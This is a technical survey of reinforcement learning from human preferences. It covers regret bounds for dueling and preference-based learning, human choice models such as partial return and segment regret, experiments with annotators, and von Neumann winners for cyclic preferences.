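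In the earlier notation, let φ have length at most 1 and w have length at most B. The features need not be sums over steps, so the best policy may again depend on the whole history. A policy's value is now its average score, whereas Chatterji and colleagues used the probability of a good label.

The regret counts both policies:

Dueling regret(K) = the sum over k = 1, …, K of V(π⋆) − ½ · [V(πₖ) + V(πₖ′)].

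Yue and Joachims counted lost comparisons instead of lost value. Pacchiano and colleagues show that the two measures agree up to constant factors when scores are small. For B = 1, the number of lost comparisons, averaged over the two policies, is between 0.13 and 0.5 times the lost value. For large B, the lost value can be much larger than the number of lost comparisons, because a policy can lose at most half a comparison per round but up to 2B in value.

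This equivalence depends on how Pacchiano and colleagues define the probability that one policy beats another, which is to apply the link function to the difference between their average scores. When outcomes are random, this probability can differ greatly from the share of comparisons a policy actually wins. Suppose the hallway always scores 0, while the playroom scores 1 three times out of four and −9 otherwise. The playroom's average is −1.5, so the definition gives it an 18% chance of beating the hallway, but people comparing individual trips would prefer the playroom 55% of the time. A learner that kept whichever policy won more comparisons would choose the playroom, despite its lower average. The *Dueling RL* learner avoids this mistake by estimating w from individual trajectories and averaging the scores afterwards.

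### How the learner picks the pair

Optimism alone is not enough, because a learner that played its most promising policy in both episodes might learn very little about how that policy compares with the others. Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm therefore uses separate steps to identify which policies could still be the best and to choose which of them to compare next.

After each answer, the learner estimates w again by penalised maximum likelihood. It keeps a policy only if its estimated value, plus a margin for uncertainty, is at least as high as the estimated value of every other policy. The margin is different for each pair of policies because it depends on how much earlier comparisons revealed about the difference between the two. The learner then plays the pair of remaining policies with the largest margin.

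Suppose the robot could also go through the garden or the cellar. It estimates that the garden is 0.6 worse than the hallway, with a margin of 0.2, so it drops the garden without having to find out exactly how bad it is. It estimates that the playroom is 0.1 worse than the hallway, with a margin of 0.3, and the cellar 0.05 worse, with a margin of 0.1. The margin between the playroom and the cellar is 0.25. Any of the remaining three routes could still be the best, so the robot compares the hallway with the playroom, the pair with the widest margin.

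The rule also makes the regret easy to bound. With high probability, the best policy is never dropped. Take any other remaining policy, and let m be its margin against the best one. Its estimated disadvantage is at most m, since the learner would otherwise have dropped it, and the estimate is off by at most m, so the true loss is at most 2m. The learner plays the pair with the largest margin, so this loss is also at most twice that pair's margin. The learner therefore loses a lot only in rounds where it collects data about a very uncertain difference. The elliptical potential lemma, which also underlies the bounds for total scores, limits the number of such rounds.

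### Upper and lower bounds

With known transitions, Pacchiano and colleagues' theorem gives dueling regret of order

[(κ + B) · d + B√(κd)] · √K,

where κ is the curvature factor. Two scores between −B and B can differ by 2B, so κ has to cover a range twice as wide as for single labels, and it is about e^(2B) instead of e^B. For d = 5 and B = 1, κ is 9.5 and the bound is about 60√K. The learner can lose at most 2B per round, so the bound becomes informative after about 900 rounds. For B = 5, κ is 22,000, and it takes 125 million rounds. These figures again omit constants and logarithms.

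The number of rounds grows with κ², whereas it grew with κ for good-or-bad labels. This is partly because the value is now the score itself, so an error in a high score causes an equally large error in the value.

If the transitions are unknown, the regret in simplified form is of order

κd√K + H²√(SAdK) + H^(3/2)S√(AdK).

The bounds in the abstract of *Dueling RL* differ from those in its theorems and omit κ, which makes them look much better for large scores.

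Pacchiano and colleagues cite the lower bound for linear bandits, where no algorithm can guarantee regret below order d√K. Learning from comparisons is no easier than learning from scores, because a learner that receives scores with the right kind of noise can produce Bradley–Terry answers by checking which of two scores is higher. The upper bound is therefore close to optimal in d and K. The lower bound doesn't contain κ, so the upper bound's heavy dependence on the reward scale may be unavoidable or may come only from the proof.

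### When both policies should count

Dueling regret fits when someone is affected by both trajectories and so wants both to be good. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a deployed system that improves by showing its users two options and asking which is better.

Cardinal regret fits when only one of the two policies matters, for instance when the learner compares each new policy with a fixed base policy whose quality doesn't matter. Kausik and colleagues also mention systems that collect good-or-bad labels from users in batches and retrain between batches. If people gave all their answers beforehand and the learner trains on a reward model derived from those answers, no user sees the bad policies, so Kausik and colleagues recommend counting the episodes it takes to find a good one.

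Low dueling regret is a stronger guarantee than low cardinal regret for one policy. Dueling regret is the average of the two policies' cardinal regrets, and neither can be negative, so if the dueling regret is sublinear, both cardinal regrets are too. But one policy can have sublinear cardinal regret while the dueling regret grows linearly. Suppose the robot makes two trips per round, one through the hallway and one through the playroom for comparison. The hallway policy has no cardinal regret, but the dueling regret is 0.05 per round, or 500 after 10,000 rounds.

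### Why the obvious reduction fails

One could apply any existing algorithm for numerical feedback to comparisons by treating the two episodes as a single episode in a doubled process, whose state is a pair of states and whose action is a pair of actions. The reward in this process is the first trajectory's reward minus the second's, and the person's answer is noisy feedback about this difference.

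Kausik and colleagues prove that this always fails, unless all policies are equally good. The algorithm maximises the difference V(π) − V(π′), which it does by playing the best policy against the worst one. Suppose the robot's worst policy is to drop the cup, with value 0. The algorithm learns to pair the hallway policy with dropping the cup, and the dueling regret approaches (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4 per round. A better algorithm only reaches this pair sooner. The answers compare only the two policies played, but the regret depends on how each of them compares with the best policy, which may not be one of the two.

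Their repair generalises the pair selection of *Dueling RL*. It keeps the confidence sets from an optimistic algorithm for numerical feedback but drops that algorithm's rule for choosing policies. A policy remains a candidate if it is the best policy under at least one model in the confidence set. From the candidates, the learner plays the pair whose difference in value varies most across the models in the set. Since either policy might be the best one, the learner does not keep playing a bad policy for long.

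The repair works for any confidence sets that contain the true model and whose prediction errors add up slowly, whatever sequence of policies the learner plays. One complication is that the learner now estimates differences between rewards, which form a larger class of functions than the rewards themselves. Kausik and colleagues show that this increases the eluder dimension by at most a factor of nine. If people give one answer per pair of trajectories, the dueling regret is of order

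S√(HAK) + √(d_E · log N · K),

where d_E is the eluder dimension of the reward functions and N is, roughly, their number.

For S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and d = 5, the part of the bound that comes from unknown transitions falls from about 2,800√K in *Dueling RL* to 63√K in Kausik and colleagues' analysis. Their framework also covers feedback during an episode and people whose hidden internal states affect their answers. Their bound still depends on the curvature factor κ, but they leave it out of the formula. They assume that the inverse of the link function has bounded slope, which amounts to assuming that κ is finite.

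### The Preference-to-Reward Interface

Wang and colleagues leave the standard algorithm as it is and put a program between it and the people. This program, the Preference-to-Reward Interface, converts comparisons into numbers. The learner first plays one episode at random and records the trajectory as a fixed reference. The interface starts with a set of all candidate reward functions. Whenever the standard algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface goes through the following steps:

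1. If it has already returned a number for this trajectory, it returns the same number again.
2. Otherwise, it computes how much better than the reference the trajectory is under each reward function in the set. If all the results lie within a narrow range, it returns one of them without asking anybody.
3. If the range is wide, it asks people m times to compare the trajectory with the reference. It then looks up which reward difference would produce the observed share of votes under the link function, and returns that difference.
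4. It removes from the set every reward function that fits the differences measured so far too poorly.

Suppose the reference is a trip through the cluttered playroom, with reward 0.4. If people prefer the hallway to this reference in 60% of their answers, the interface returns ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. They prefer the clear playroom to it in about 65% of their answers, so the interface returns 0.6. The standard algorithm then works with rewards of 0.4 for the hallway and 0.6 or 0 for the playroom. These rewards are all 0.4 too low, but this doesn't matter because the hallway policy is still better by 0.1.

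The numbers are slightly wrong, so the algorithm has to tolerate errors. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds a policy within ε of the best when every reward is off by up to g(ε). Algorithms for a table of states and actions tolerate errors of about ε/H. By their theorem, a robust algorithm needs no more episodes with the interface than it would with true rewards, and the number of human answers is at most of order

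d_R² · κ² / g(ε)²,

where d_R is the eluder dimension of the reward functions after adding an arbitrary constant to each.

The formula doesn't contain the number of episodes, so once the interface has narrowed down the rewards, the algorithm can continue for millions of episodes without asking another question. If it asked people about every trajectory, their workload would grow with the length of training, and training would have to pause for each answer. Learning the whole reward function in advance would require trajectories from all the relevant parts of the environment, and without a good existing dataset, collecting them is at least as hard as the original learning problem.

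Dueling regret would be the wrong measure because the reference trajectory is a recording, so nobody has to experience a bad second trajectory in every round. The theorem bounds the number of episodes needed to find a good policy. For cardinal regret, Wang and colleagues modify an existing optimistic algorithm to use a comparison with the reference in every episode. Unknown rewards contribute regret of order Hκ√(d_R · log N · K).

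### How many answers people have to give

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning. Their theorem supports this when difficulty is measured by the number of episodes. But the interface shifts work to the people comparing trajectories, and the amount of work depends mainly on κ.

The most favourable case is a tabular problem in which people compare single state-action pairs, so that the rewards differ by at most 1 and κ is about 5. For S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and a shortfall of ε = 1 out of a possible 10, the bounds are 40,000 episodes and 4.1 million human answers. The second figure is very pessimistic. There are only 40 state-action pairs, and about 500 comparisons are enough to measure the reward of one pair to within 0.1, so 20,000 answers should be enough. The general theorem's bound is larger because it controls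 the sum of squared errors over all the measured rewards, and because it contains κ².

The factor κ is squared because the analysis assumes as little as possible about the link function. After m answers, the observed share of votes may be off by about 1/√m. Where the link function has slope 1/κ, the error in the reward difference is κ/√m, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100κ² answers. But with a logistic link, people are almost unanimous wherever the function is flat, so the share of votes varies much less. Once the analysis accounts for this, about 100κ answers are enough.

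| Reward difference | Curvature factor κ | Answers to measure it to within 0.1, using only the slope | Answers with a logistic link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2,600 | 510 |
| 5 | 150 | 2.3 million | 15,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 49 billion | 2.2 million |

In the last row, only about 100 of the 2.2 million answers go against the better trajectory, and the learner infers the size of the difference from that small number. The number of answers needed still grows exponentially with the reward difference. When people compare whole trajectories, that difference can be as large as H, and the theorem's bound on the number of answers then grows as e^(2H).

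The fixed reference makes this worse. As the learner improves, its trajectories score further above the one random trajectory they are compared with, and the answers become more lopsided. The learner in *Dueling RL* eventually compares two good policies, whose scores are close together where the curve is steep, but its regret bound doesn't use this. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure could replace the smallest slope over the whole range, which might remove the exponential dependence on H.

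The main result does not reflect two further drawbacks. If people compare whole trajectories, the interface gives the algorithm one number per trajectory, so the algorithm has to learn from total rewards, which is harder than learning from the reward at each step. Adding an arbitrary constant to the reward functions can also increase their eluder dimension. For linear rewards the increase is negligible. For general classes, Wang and colleagues prove only that the dimension grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, which makes the bound on the number of answers grow as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

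### Why the learner has to know the noise

The interface converts vote shares into rewards by inverting the link function. The learner must therefore know this function, and it can't be flat anywhere in the relevant range. Wang and colleagues prove two lemmas showing that the best policy may be impossible to determine if either condition fails.

The lemma about flat links applies to the person in the robot's house who never makes a mistake. That person's answers are consistent with rewards that make the hallway better by 0.1, and also with rewards that make the playroom better by 0.05. Wang and colleagues' proof also uses a choice between a certain, middling outcome and a coin flip between a better and a worse one.

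This makes regret linear in the number of episodes. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so it behaves the same way in both. If it chooses the playroom in a share q of the episodes, it loses an average of 0.1q per episode in one case and 0.05(1 − q) in the other. For any q, at least one of these losses is 0.033 or more.

Noisy answers remove this ambiguity only if the learner knows how the frequency of errors depends on the reward difference. The other lemma concerns a learner that doesn't. Suppose there are three outcomes, a, b and c, and people prefer a to b 70% of the time, b to c 80%, and a to c 90.3%. Under a logistic link, the rewards are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. But the same percentages also fit rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3 under a link that rises in a straight line with slope 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and with slope 0.516 after that. Now let the learner choose between b for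 certain and a gamble that gives a with probability 0.61 and c otherwise. Under the logistic link the gamble is worth −0.02, so b is better. Under the other link it is worth 0.005, so the gamble is better. (Wang and colleagues print the two probabilities the wrong way round, and with their numbers b is better under both links.)

The ambiguity in this example is small, because the two links disagree only about gambles in which the probability of a is between 60% and 62%, and a wrong choice there loses little expected reward. Links that differ more in shape can disagree about many more gambles. An error in scale alone does not change the order of the policies. If people answer according to σ(2x) and the learner assumes σ(x), the learner doubles every reward difference. With the wrong shape, the learner stretches some differences more than others, so it can misrank a policy with random outcomes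 against one with a certain outcome.

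## What experiments with people say about these models (from 2022)

The proofs for comparisons assume that people tend to prefer the trajectory with the higher total reward. Testing this assumption requires knowing which rewards people have in mind, so Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, taught people a reward function before asking them to compare trajectories.

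### Partial return and segment regret

People in these experiments compare segments, which are short pieces of a trajectory. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, they judge a segment by its partial return, the sum of its rewards:

P(first preferred to second) = σ(partial return of first − partial return of second).

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions were. Let V⋆(s) be the highest average reward that any policy can still earn from state s, and Q⋆(s, a) the highest it can still earn after taking action a there. The difference V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a) is zero for a best action and positive for any other. Segment regret is the sum of these differences over the steps of the segment, and the model becomes

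P(first preferred to second) = σ(segment regret of second − segment regret of first).

Segment regret describes one segment that a person looks at, whereas the learner's regret accumulates over all episodes. If actions have certain effects, the sum simplifies to

segment regret = V⋆(start) − [partial return + V⋆(end)],

so the start and end of the segment matter as well as the rewards along the way.

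Suppose a delivery van earns 50 for the move that reaches its destination and pays 1 for every other move, except that moving onto a cell with a coin is free. The van is ten moves from the destination, so it can still earn 50 − 9 = 41. In one segment, it drives three cells towards the destination. In the other, it drives three cells away and finds a coin on the last one.

| Segment | Partial return | Value at the end | Segment regret |
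|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | 44 | 41 − (−3 + 44) = 0 |
| Away from it, with a coin | −2 | 38 | 41 − (−2 + 38) = 5 |

A person who goes by partial return has a 73% chance of picking the van that drives away, while a person who goes by segment regret has a 99.3% chance of picking the other van.

The two models agree when people compare whole episodes that begin in the same state and transitions are deterministic, because the value at the end is zero and the value at the start cancels. Most of the regret bounds for comparisons concern whole episodes, so for them the choice of model matters only when transitions are random. In the robot's house, choosing the playroom door lowers the return by 0.1 on average, so every trip through the playroom has a segment regret of 0.1, whether or not there are toys on the floor. A person who goes by segment regret picks the hallway over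 the clear playroom in 52.5% of comparisons, while a person who goes by partial return does so in 45%.

A learner that wrongly assumes partial return still finds the right policy here, because it estimates that both kinds of playroom trip are worth 0.1 less than the hallway. In general, the segment regret of a policy's whole episodes averages V(π⋆) − V(π), so the learner can learn negative segment regret as if it were the reward and still rank every policy correctly. This requires the learner's class of reward functions to include negative segment regret, and a class built from a short list of features may not.

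### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues used a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Other moves give −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick, and a roadblock subtracts 1 from that while a coin adds 1. The instructions stated these rewards in dollars. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, practised on maps that introduced one or two rules at a time. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments, and could also answer "same" or "can't tell".

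The experimenters excluded 58 of the 143 participants based on a comprehension survey and another 35 for preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 usable answers about 1,245 different pairs. The results therefore describe the most careful third of the participants. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward can't filter people by their answers this way.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models by fitting the scale of the rewards to nine tenths of the answers and predicting the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. The table shows the average logarithmic loss and the corresponding probability, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to people's actual answers.

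| Model | Loss on held-out answers | Probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Segment regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, rewards and end | 0.548 | 58% |

Segment regret predicts people's answers better than partial return, but neither predicts them well. When the model has separate weights, the best fit has a weight of 1 on the rewards, 0.94 on the value at the end and −0.53 on the value at the start. Segment regret corresponds to weights of 1, 1 and −1, and partial return to 1, 0 and 0. People therefore cared almost as much about where the van ended up as about what it earned on the way, but they adjusted for where it started only about half as much as segment regret does.

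Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since no model can get a loss below 0.693 on a "same" answer. The data can't show how much of the rest comes from disagreement between people, because more than half of the pairs received only one answer. Knox and colleagues also allowed for a fixed chance that a person answers at random, but this didn't improve the fit of any model.

A learner then inferred rewards for six features of the game from the answers and computed the best policy for those rewards. A policy counted as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal policies. With between 18 and 90 answers, the segment regret model did so more often than the other model.

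In simulations on 100 random maps, each model also generated answers for a learner that assumed the same model. The learner with segment regret did better at every dataset size, with and without noise. A correct segment regret model therefore gets more out of the same number of answers, so its advantage doesn't depend only on how people answer.

### What the answers reveal under each model

The partial return learner succeeded only because Knox and colleagues collected extra data for it. When trained on only the first batch, which contained about four fifths of the answers, it always did worse than random driving. In that batch, the two segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending, so adding a constant to the reward of every move did not change the answer probabilities.

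Such a constant is harmless when all episodes have H steps. But the van's episodes end when it reaches its destination, so a learner that infers a reward of +1 per move instead of −1 will drive around forever. More answers of the same kind can't correct this mistake, so Knox and colleagues added pairs in which one segment ended earlier than the other.

Segment regret provably doesn't have this problem. Every reward function that best fits the person's choices has the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof assumes that every possible pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often. The person must pick the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and pick each exactly half the time if their regret is equal. The learner must assume the same model of how the person chooses and consider all reward functions.

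The proof first shows that a best-fitting reward function reproduces the person's ranking of all segments. The segments with zero segment regret, which consist entirely of best actions, are at the top of this ranking. Since every best action in every state occurs in one of these segments, the ranking determines which actions are best, and therefore which policies are best.

This argument holds even without noise in the answers. In the earlier example of the robot's house, the error-free person's answers fitted both a reward function that favoured the hallway and one that favoured the playroom. If that person goes by segment regret, they prefer the hallway to any playroom trip under the first reward function and any playroom trip to the hallway under the second, so one comparison is enough to tell the two functions apart. Partial return can also fail to identify the best policies when segments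 have only one step and the learner doesn't know the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count.

The theorem avoids the problem by assuming that people know much more. To recognise a trip through the playroom as a mistake even when the floor was clear, a person has to know how often toys lie there and which route is best on average. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and they designed a game in which bad moves are easy to spot even though the best ones are hard to find.

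Segment regret also makes the learner's task harder. Each candidate reward function has its own V⋆, so testing how well it fits the answers involves solving a planning problem. Knox and colleagues approximated V⋆ using a stored collection of policies. The regret proofs for linear rewards also don't apply directly, because V⋆ is a maximum over policies, which isn't linear in the unknown weights.

### Feedback that depends on the current policy

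Segment regret compares behaviour with the best policy. Earlier experiments, in which people trained a learner by praise and correction, suggest that people also judge behaviour by comparing it with what the learner usually does.

TAMER, an early method of this kind, uses all past feedback to predict the feedback for each state and action, then picks the action with the highest prediction. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) classifies TAMER as policy-independent because TAMER assumes that the feedback for an action doesn't depend on the learner's current policy.

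In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption on Mechanical Turk. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell quickly without crossing green ones, and scored each step between −50 and 50. The dog's behaviour was scripted. Depending on the group, in the first two episodes it crossed the green cells, took a permitted detour or took the shortest permitted route. In the third, every dog took the detour. The table shows the scores for the first step of that episode, which was identical in all groups.

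| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punished it otherwise. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations above 20, but the first group differed significantly from each of the others.

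MacGlashan and colleagues model feedback as the advantage of an action over the current policy. This explains why trainers give less praise as a learner improves, since a good action has no advantage once the learner always takes it. Their algorithm, COACH, makes an action more likely in proportion to the feedback it receives. They prove that COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage on average. They also used it to teach a physical robot five behaviours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks.

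The advantage doesn't fully explain the results of the dog experiment, though. A dog that took the detour every time didn't improve or get worse, so its advantage was zero, yet people gave it the lowest average score. They may have judged it both by its progress and by how far it still was from the goal.

The confidence sets in regret proofs require the distribution of answers about a given trajectory to stay the same throughout, and policy-dependent feedback violates this assumption. Suppose the robot starts out dropping the cup every day, for a value of 0. When it first tries the playroom, the person gives it an average score of 0.7 for the improvement. Once the playroom has become a habit, the robot tries the hallway for the first time and the person gives it an average of only 0.1. Both scores measure improvement correctly, so the hallway is worth 0.1 more than the playroom. A learner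 that treats the scores as rewards ranks the playroom 0.6 above the hallway, so its confidence set may exclude the true rewards and the regret bound may fail.

The bounds for ratings that change between episodes can cover one version of this problem. Suppose the score for an episode equals, on average, the sum of the advantages of its actions over the current policy πₖ. Any other policy π would then have scored V(π) − V(πₖ) on average, while πₖ scores 0. Over all episodes, the best fixed policy therefore outscores the learner by the learner's cardinal regret. An algorithm like Lancewicki and Mansour's would keep its √K guarantee if its proof allows rewards to depend on the learner's earlier behaviour. The guarantee would also require people's scores to match the advantage on average, and the scores in the dog experiment did not.

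### Training people to fit the model

Experimenters can try to change how people answer to fit the model, rather than change the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game: displaying each segment's partial return or regret on the screen, training people to calculate one of these quantities, and changing only the wording of the question. A control group compared segments without any of this help.

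| Change | People in each group | Fit to partial return | Fit to segment regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity displayed on screen | 39 to 43 | better | better |
| Training | 10 | better | better |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | better | no real change |
| Question reworded | 9 | slightly better | no significant change |
| Question reworded, random transitions | 10 | not tested | no significant change |

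Showing people the quantity requires knowing the true reward, so engineers can't do it in practice. Training people to calculate it doesn't require that knowledge, but it demands more of them. Participants who learned to calculate segment regret in one game and then had to learn a second game gave answers that fitted segment regret no better than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. These participants reported more difficulty concentrating and following the model than those who had learned to calculate partial return. But the control group's answers already fitted segment regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

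The question meant to encourage people to use partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the one for segment regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Only the wording for partial return had a significant effect, and that effect was small.

In the game with random transitions, one group was asked a question meant to favour a third model, change in expected return. This model scores a segment by its partial return plus the value of its end state minus the value of its start state, so a lucky outcome counts in the segment's favour even if the decision was poor. For whole episodes with the same start state, it gives the same answers as partial return. The question didn't significantly shift answers towards this model, but it did shift them towards segment regret. When outcomes are random, the choice of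 model matters for regret bounds on whole episodes. This is the only one of these experiments in which people compared segments with random outcomes, and it had just 30 participants.

People trained to use the partial return model followed it more closely, but the policies learned from their answers were worse than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's identifiability problems. Yet they write in their conclusion that all the training interventions led to better-aligned rewards, which contradicts their results for this group.

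The samples are small, and the statistical tests use answers rather than people as the unit of analysis. Each person in the training experiment judged 50 pairs, so ten people contribute up to 500 data points that are not independent. The results may therefore carry over to other people less reliably than the significance levels suggest.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators changed their judgements because they believed a system would learn from them, and in which different annotators interpreted the same principles differently.

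### Whether a simple model is good enough

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that a realistic model of feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. The title refers to the family of choice models that includes the logistic comparison model. Feedback is personal because an expert can judge situations that a novice can't, and conscientious people may evaluate a learner differently from careless ones. It is contextual because a doctor checking a medical system may take more care than someone using a phone assistant. It is dynamic because people learn, get tired and lose motivation.

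Their paper is a call for research and does not measure these effects. The experiments with the dog and the delivery game support the claim that feedback is dynamic and depends on how the experimenter asks for it. Lindner and El-Assady concede that researchers use simple models because they make learning tractable, and that more realistic models will probably make it harder.

A defender of simple models could reply that a learner only needs to rank policies correctly, and that many errors average out. Suppose the person in the robot's house answers at random a fifth of the time. They now prefer the hallway to the cluttered playroom in 58% of comparisons instead of 60%, and to the clear playroom in 46% instead of 45%. A learner that doesn't account for the random answers infers reward differences of 0.32 and −0.16 instead of 0.4 and −0.2. Both differences shrink by about a fifth, so the hallway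 remains the better policy. A habit of picking whichever trajectory appears first has the same effect if the learner randomises the order.

Even random errors distort large differences. With the same random answers, a true difference of 5 looks like 2.1, while small differences keep four fifths of their size. The learner then assumes a link function of the wrong shape, so it can misrank policies.

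Systematic errors don't average out. If the person overrates the clear playroom by 0.3 because they like a tidy floor, the playroom seems to be worth 0.85 on average and the hallway 0.8. More answers only make the learner more confident in the wrong policy, and its regret grows by 0.1 per episode. Later regret bounds therefore include an explicit limit on such biases.

The delivery experiment partly supports the defenders. With enough answers, and with pairs that showed the cost of a move, partial return led to near-optimal policies even though it described people's answers less accurately. But the learner had only six reward features to estimate, and the experimenters had already excluded 93 of the 143 participants.

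### A regret-based method for language models

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply segment regret to training language models. Based on earlier work in cognitive psychology, they argue that a person who reads part of a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the writer could have done instead.

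Their method, RePO, measures the regret of a step o after a text q as V^(π⋆)(q) − Q^μ(q, o), where μ is the model that wrote the text. Knox and colleagues assume the best possible continuation after each action, whereas RePO assumes that μ continues in its own way. Kim and colleagues show that this regret equals

−α · [log(π⋆(o | q)/π_ref(o | q)) − D],

where π_ref is the reference policy, α sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it, and D measures how far μ departs from the best policy π⋆ in the rest of the text. The logarithm also appears in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. D is what RePO adds.

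The experiments test whether RePO's training objective produces better language models. For general questions, four language models wrote answers and a fifth, GPT-5-mini, scored them to create about 16,000 preference pairs. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. Language models also judged the trained models' answers to general questions. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, a model with 4 billion parameters achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 55% after training with RePO and 33% after DPO.

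These preferences come from software, so the results can't show whether people judge text by segment regret. Success on the benchmarks also doesn't show which theory of human judgement is correct. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which assumes that people give losses more weight than gains, reached 52% on the same test and beat RePO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, by 64% to 60%.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues cut off the ends of correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse than the originals, on the grounds that people also judge incomplete reasoning less favourably. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised DPO's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but left RePO's almost unchanged. They conclude that RePO already builds in this preference for complete solutions. Because the researchers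 assigned the labels by rule, the experiment assumes that people share the preference.

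## Preferences that no reward function explains (from 2023)

The partial return and segment regret models both score trajectories and assume that people tend to prefer the one with the better score. Scores always rank trajectories from best to worst, but preferences can also form a cycle, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Three routes in a circle

Suppose three people live in the robot's house, and the robot can carry the cup through the hallway, the garden or the cellar. Anna ranks the routes in that order. Ben's order is garden, cellar, hallway, and Carla's is cellar, hallway, garden. Each person picks the route they rank higher in 80% of comparisons, and the robot doesn't know who is answering. Two of the three rank the hallway above the garden, so the hallway wins ⅔ · 0.8 + ⅓ · 0.2 = 60% of comparisons with the garden. In the same way, the garden beats the cellar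 and the cellar beats the hallway, each 60% of the time.

No reward function can reproduce these answers, because the hallway's reward would have to be higher than the garden's, the garden's higher than the cellar's, and the cellar's higher than the hallway's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% win rate requires a reward difference of about 0.41, so the three comparisons together would require the hallway's reward to be about 1.22 higher than itself.

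If a learner fits the Bradley–Terry model anyway, its result depends on how often it asks about each pair. If it asks about each pair equally often, it infers that all three routes are equally good. If it compares the hallway with the garden ten times as often as each of the other pairs, it rates the hallway 0.35 above the garden, with the cellar halfway between. If it asks mostly about the garden and the cellar, it rates the garden highest. Collecting more answers in the same proportions doesn't change the result.

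"The optimal policy" is undefined here too, because without a reward no policy has the highest value. There is no Condorcet winner (a policy that beats every other in direct comparisons) to use instead, because each of the three routes loses to another.

### The von Neumann winner

In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) solved this problem by letting the learner randomise. A von Neumann winner is a policy, possibly randomised, that people prefer at least half the time when they compare it with any other policy. In the robot's house, the von Neumann winner takes each route with probability one third. Its win rate against the hallway is ⅓ · 0.5 + ⅓ · 0.4 + ⅓ · 0.6 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.5 against the garden and the cellar. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because every policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with itself.

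Such a policy always exists. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the player whose trajectory people prefer wins. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a randomised strategy that guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. That value is one half because both players have the same options. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner, so the concept generalises that of a Condorcet winner.

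Dudík and colleagues tested how often a Condorcet winner exists, using 136 web-ranking methods and simulated clicks. The probability that one method beat all the others fell rapidly as the number of methods increased. In more than a million simulated problems, the von Neumann winner never mixed more than five methods, and usually mixed three or used just one.

The Borda winner, the policy with the highest average win rate against the others, is a simpler choice, but it can change when someone adds a copy of an existing option. If the garden has two identical paths, the hallway's average win rate against the other routes rises from 50% to 53%, and the hallway becomes the Borda winner. The von Neumann winner changes only by splitting the garden's one-third probability between the two paths. Copies matter in reinforcement learning because a large class of policies may contain many that behave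 identically.

### Which opponent regret should use

*Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to episodes with many steps. The learner chooses and plays pairs of policies much as in *Dueling RL*, but the probability of each answer can be any function of the two trajectories from a class with bounded eluder dimension. The only other condition on the function is that swapping the trajectories swaps the probabilities. Chen and colleagues assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other. Wang and colleagues point out that this assumption always holds, because the policy may be randomised.

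Chen and colleagues define regret as the rate at which the best policy would beat the policies played, minus one half. This regret grows as √K times a polynomial in H and the complexity of the transition and preference classes. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) also measures regret against the von Neumann winner.

This definition fails in the robot's house because the von Neumann winner beats each route half the time, so the regret is zero whatever the robot does. A robot that always takes the hallway has zero regret, even though people prefer the cellar to the hallway 60% of the time. The same problem arises whenever the winner is a mixture, because it ties with each of the policies it mixes.

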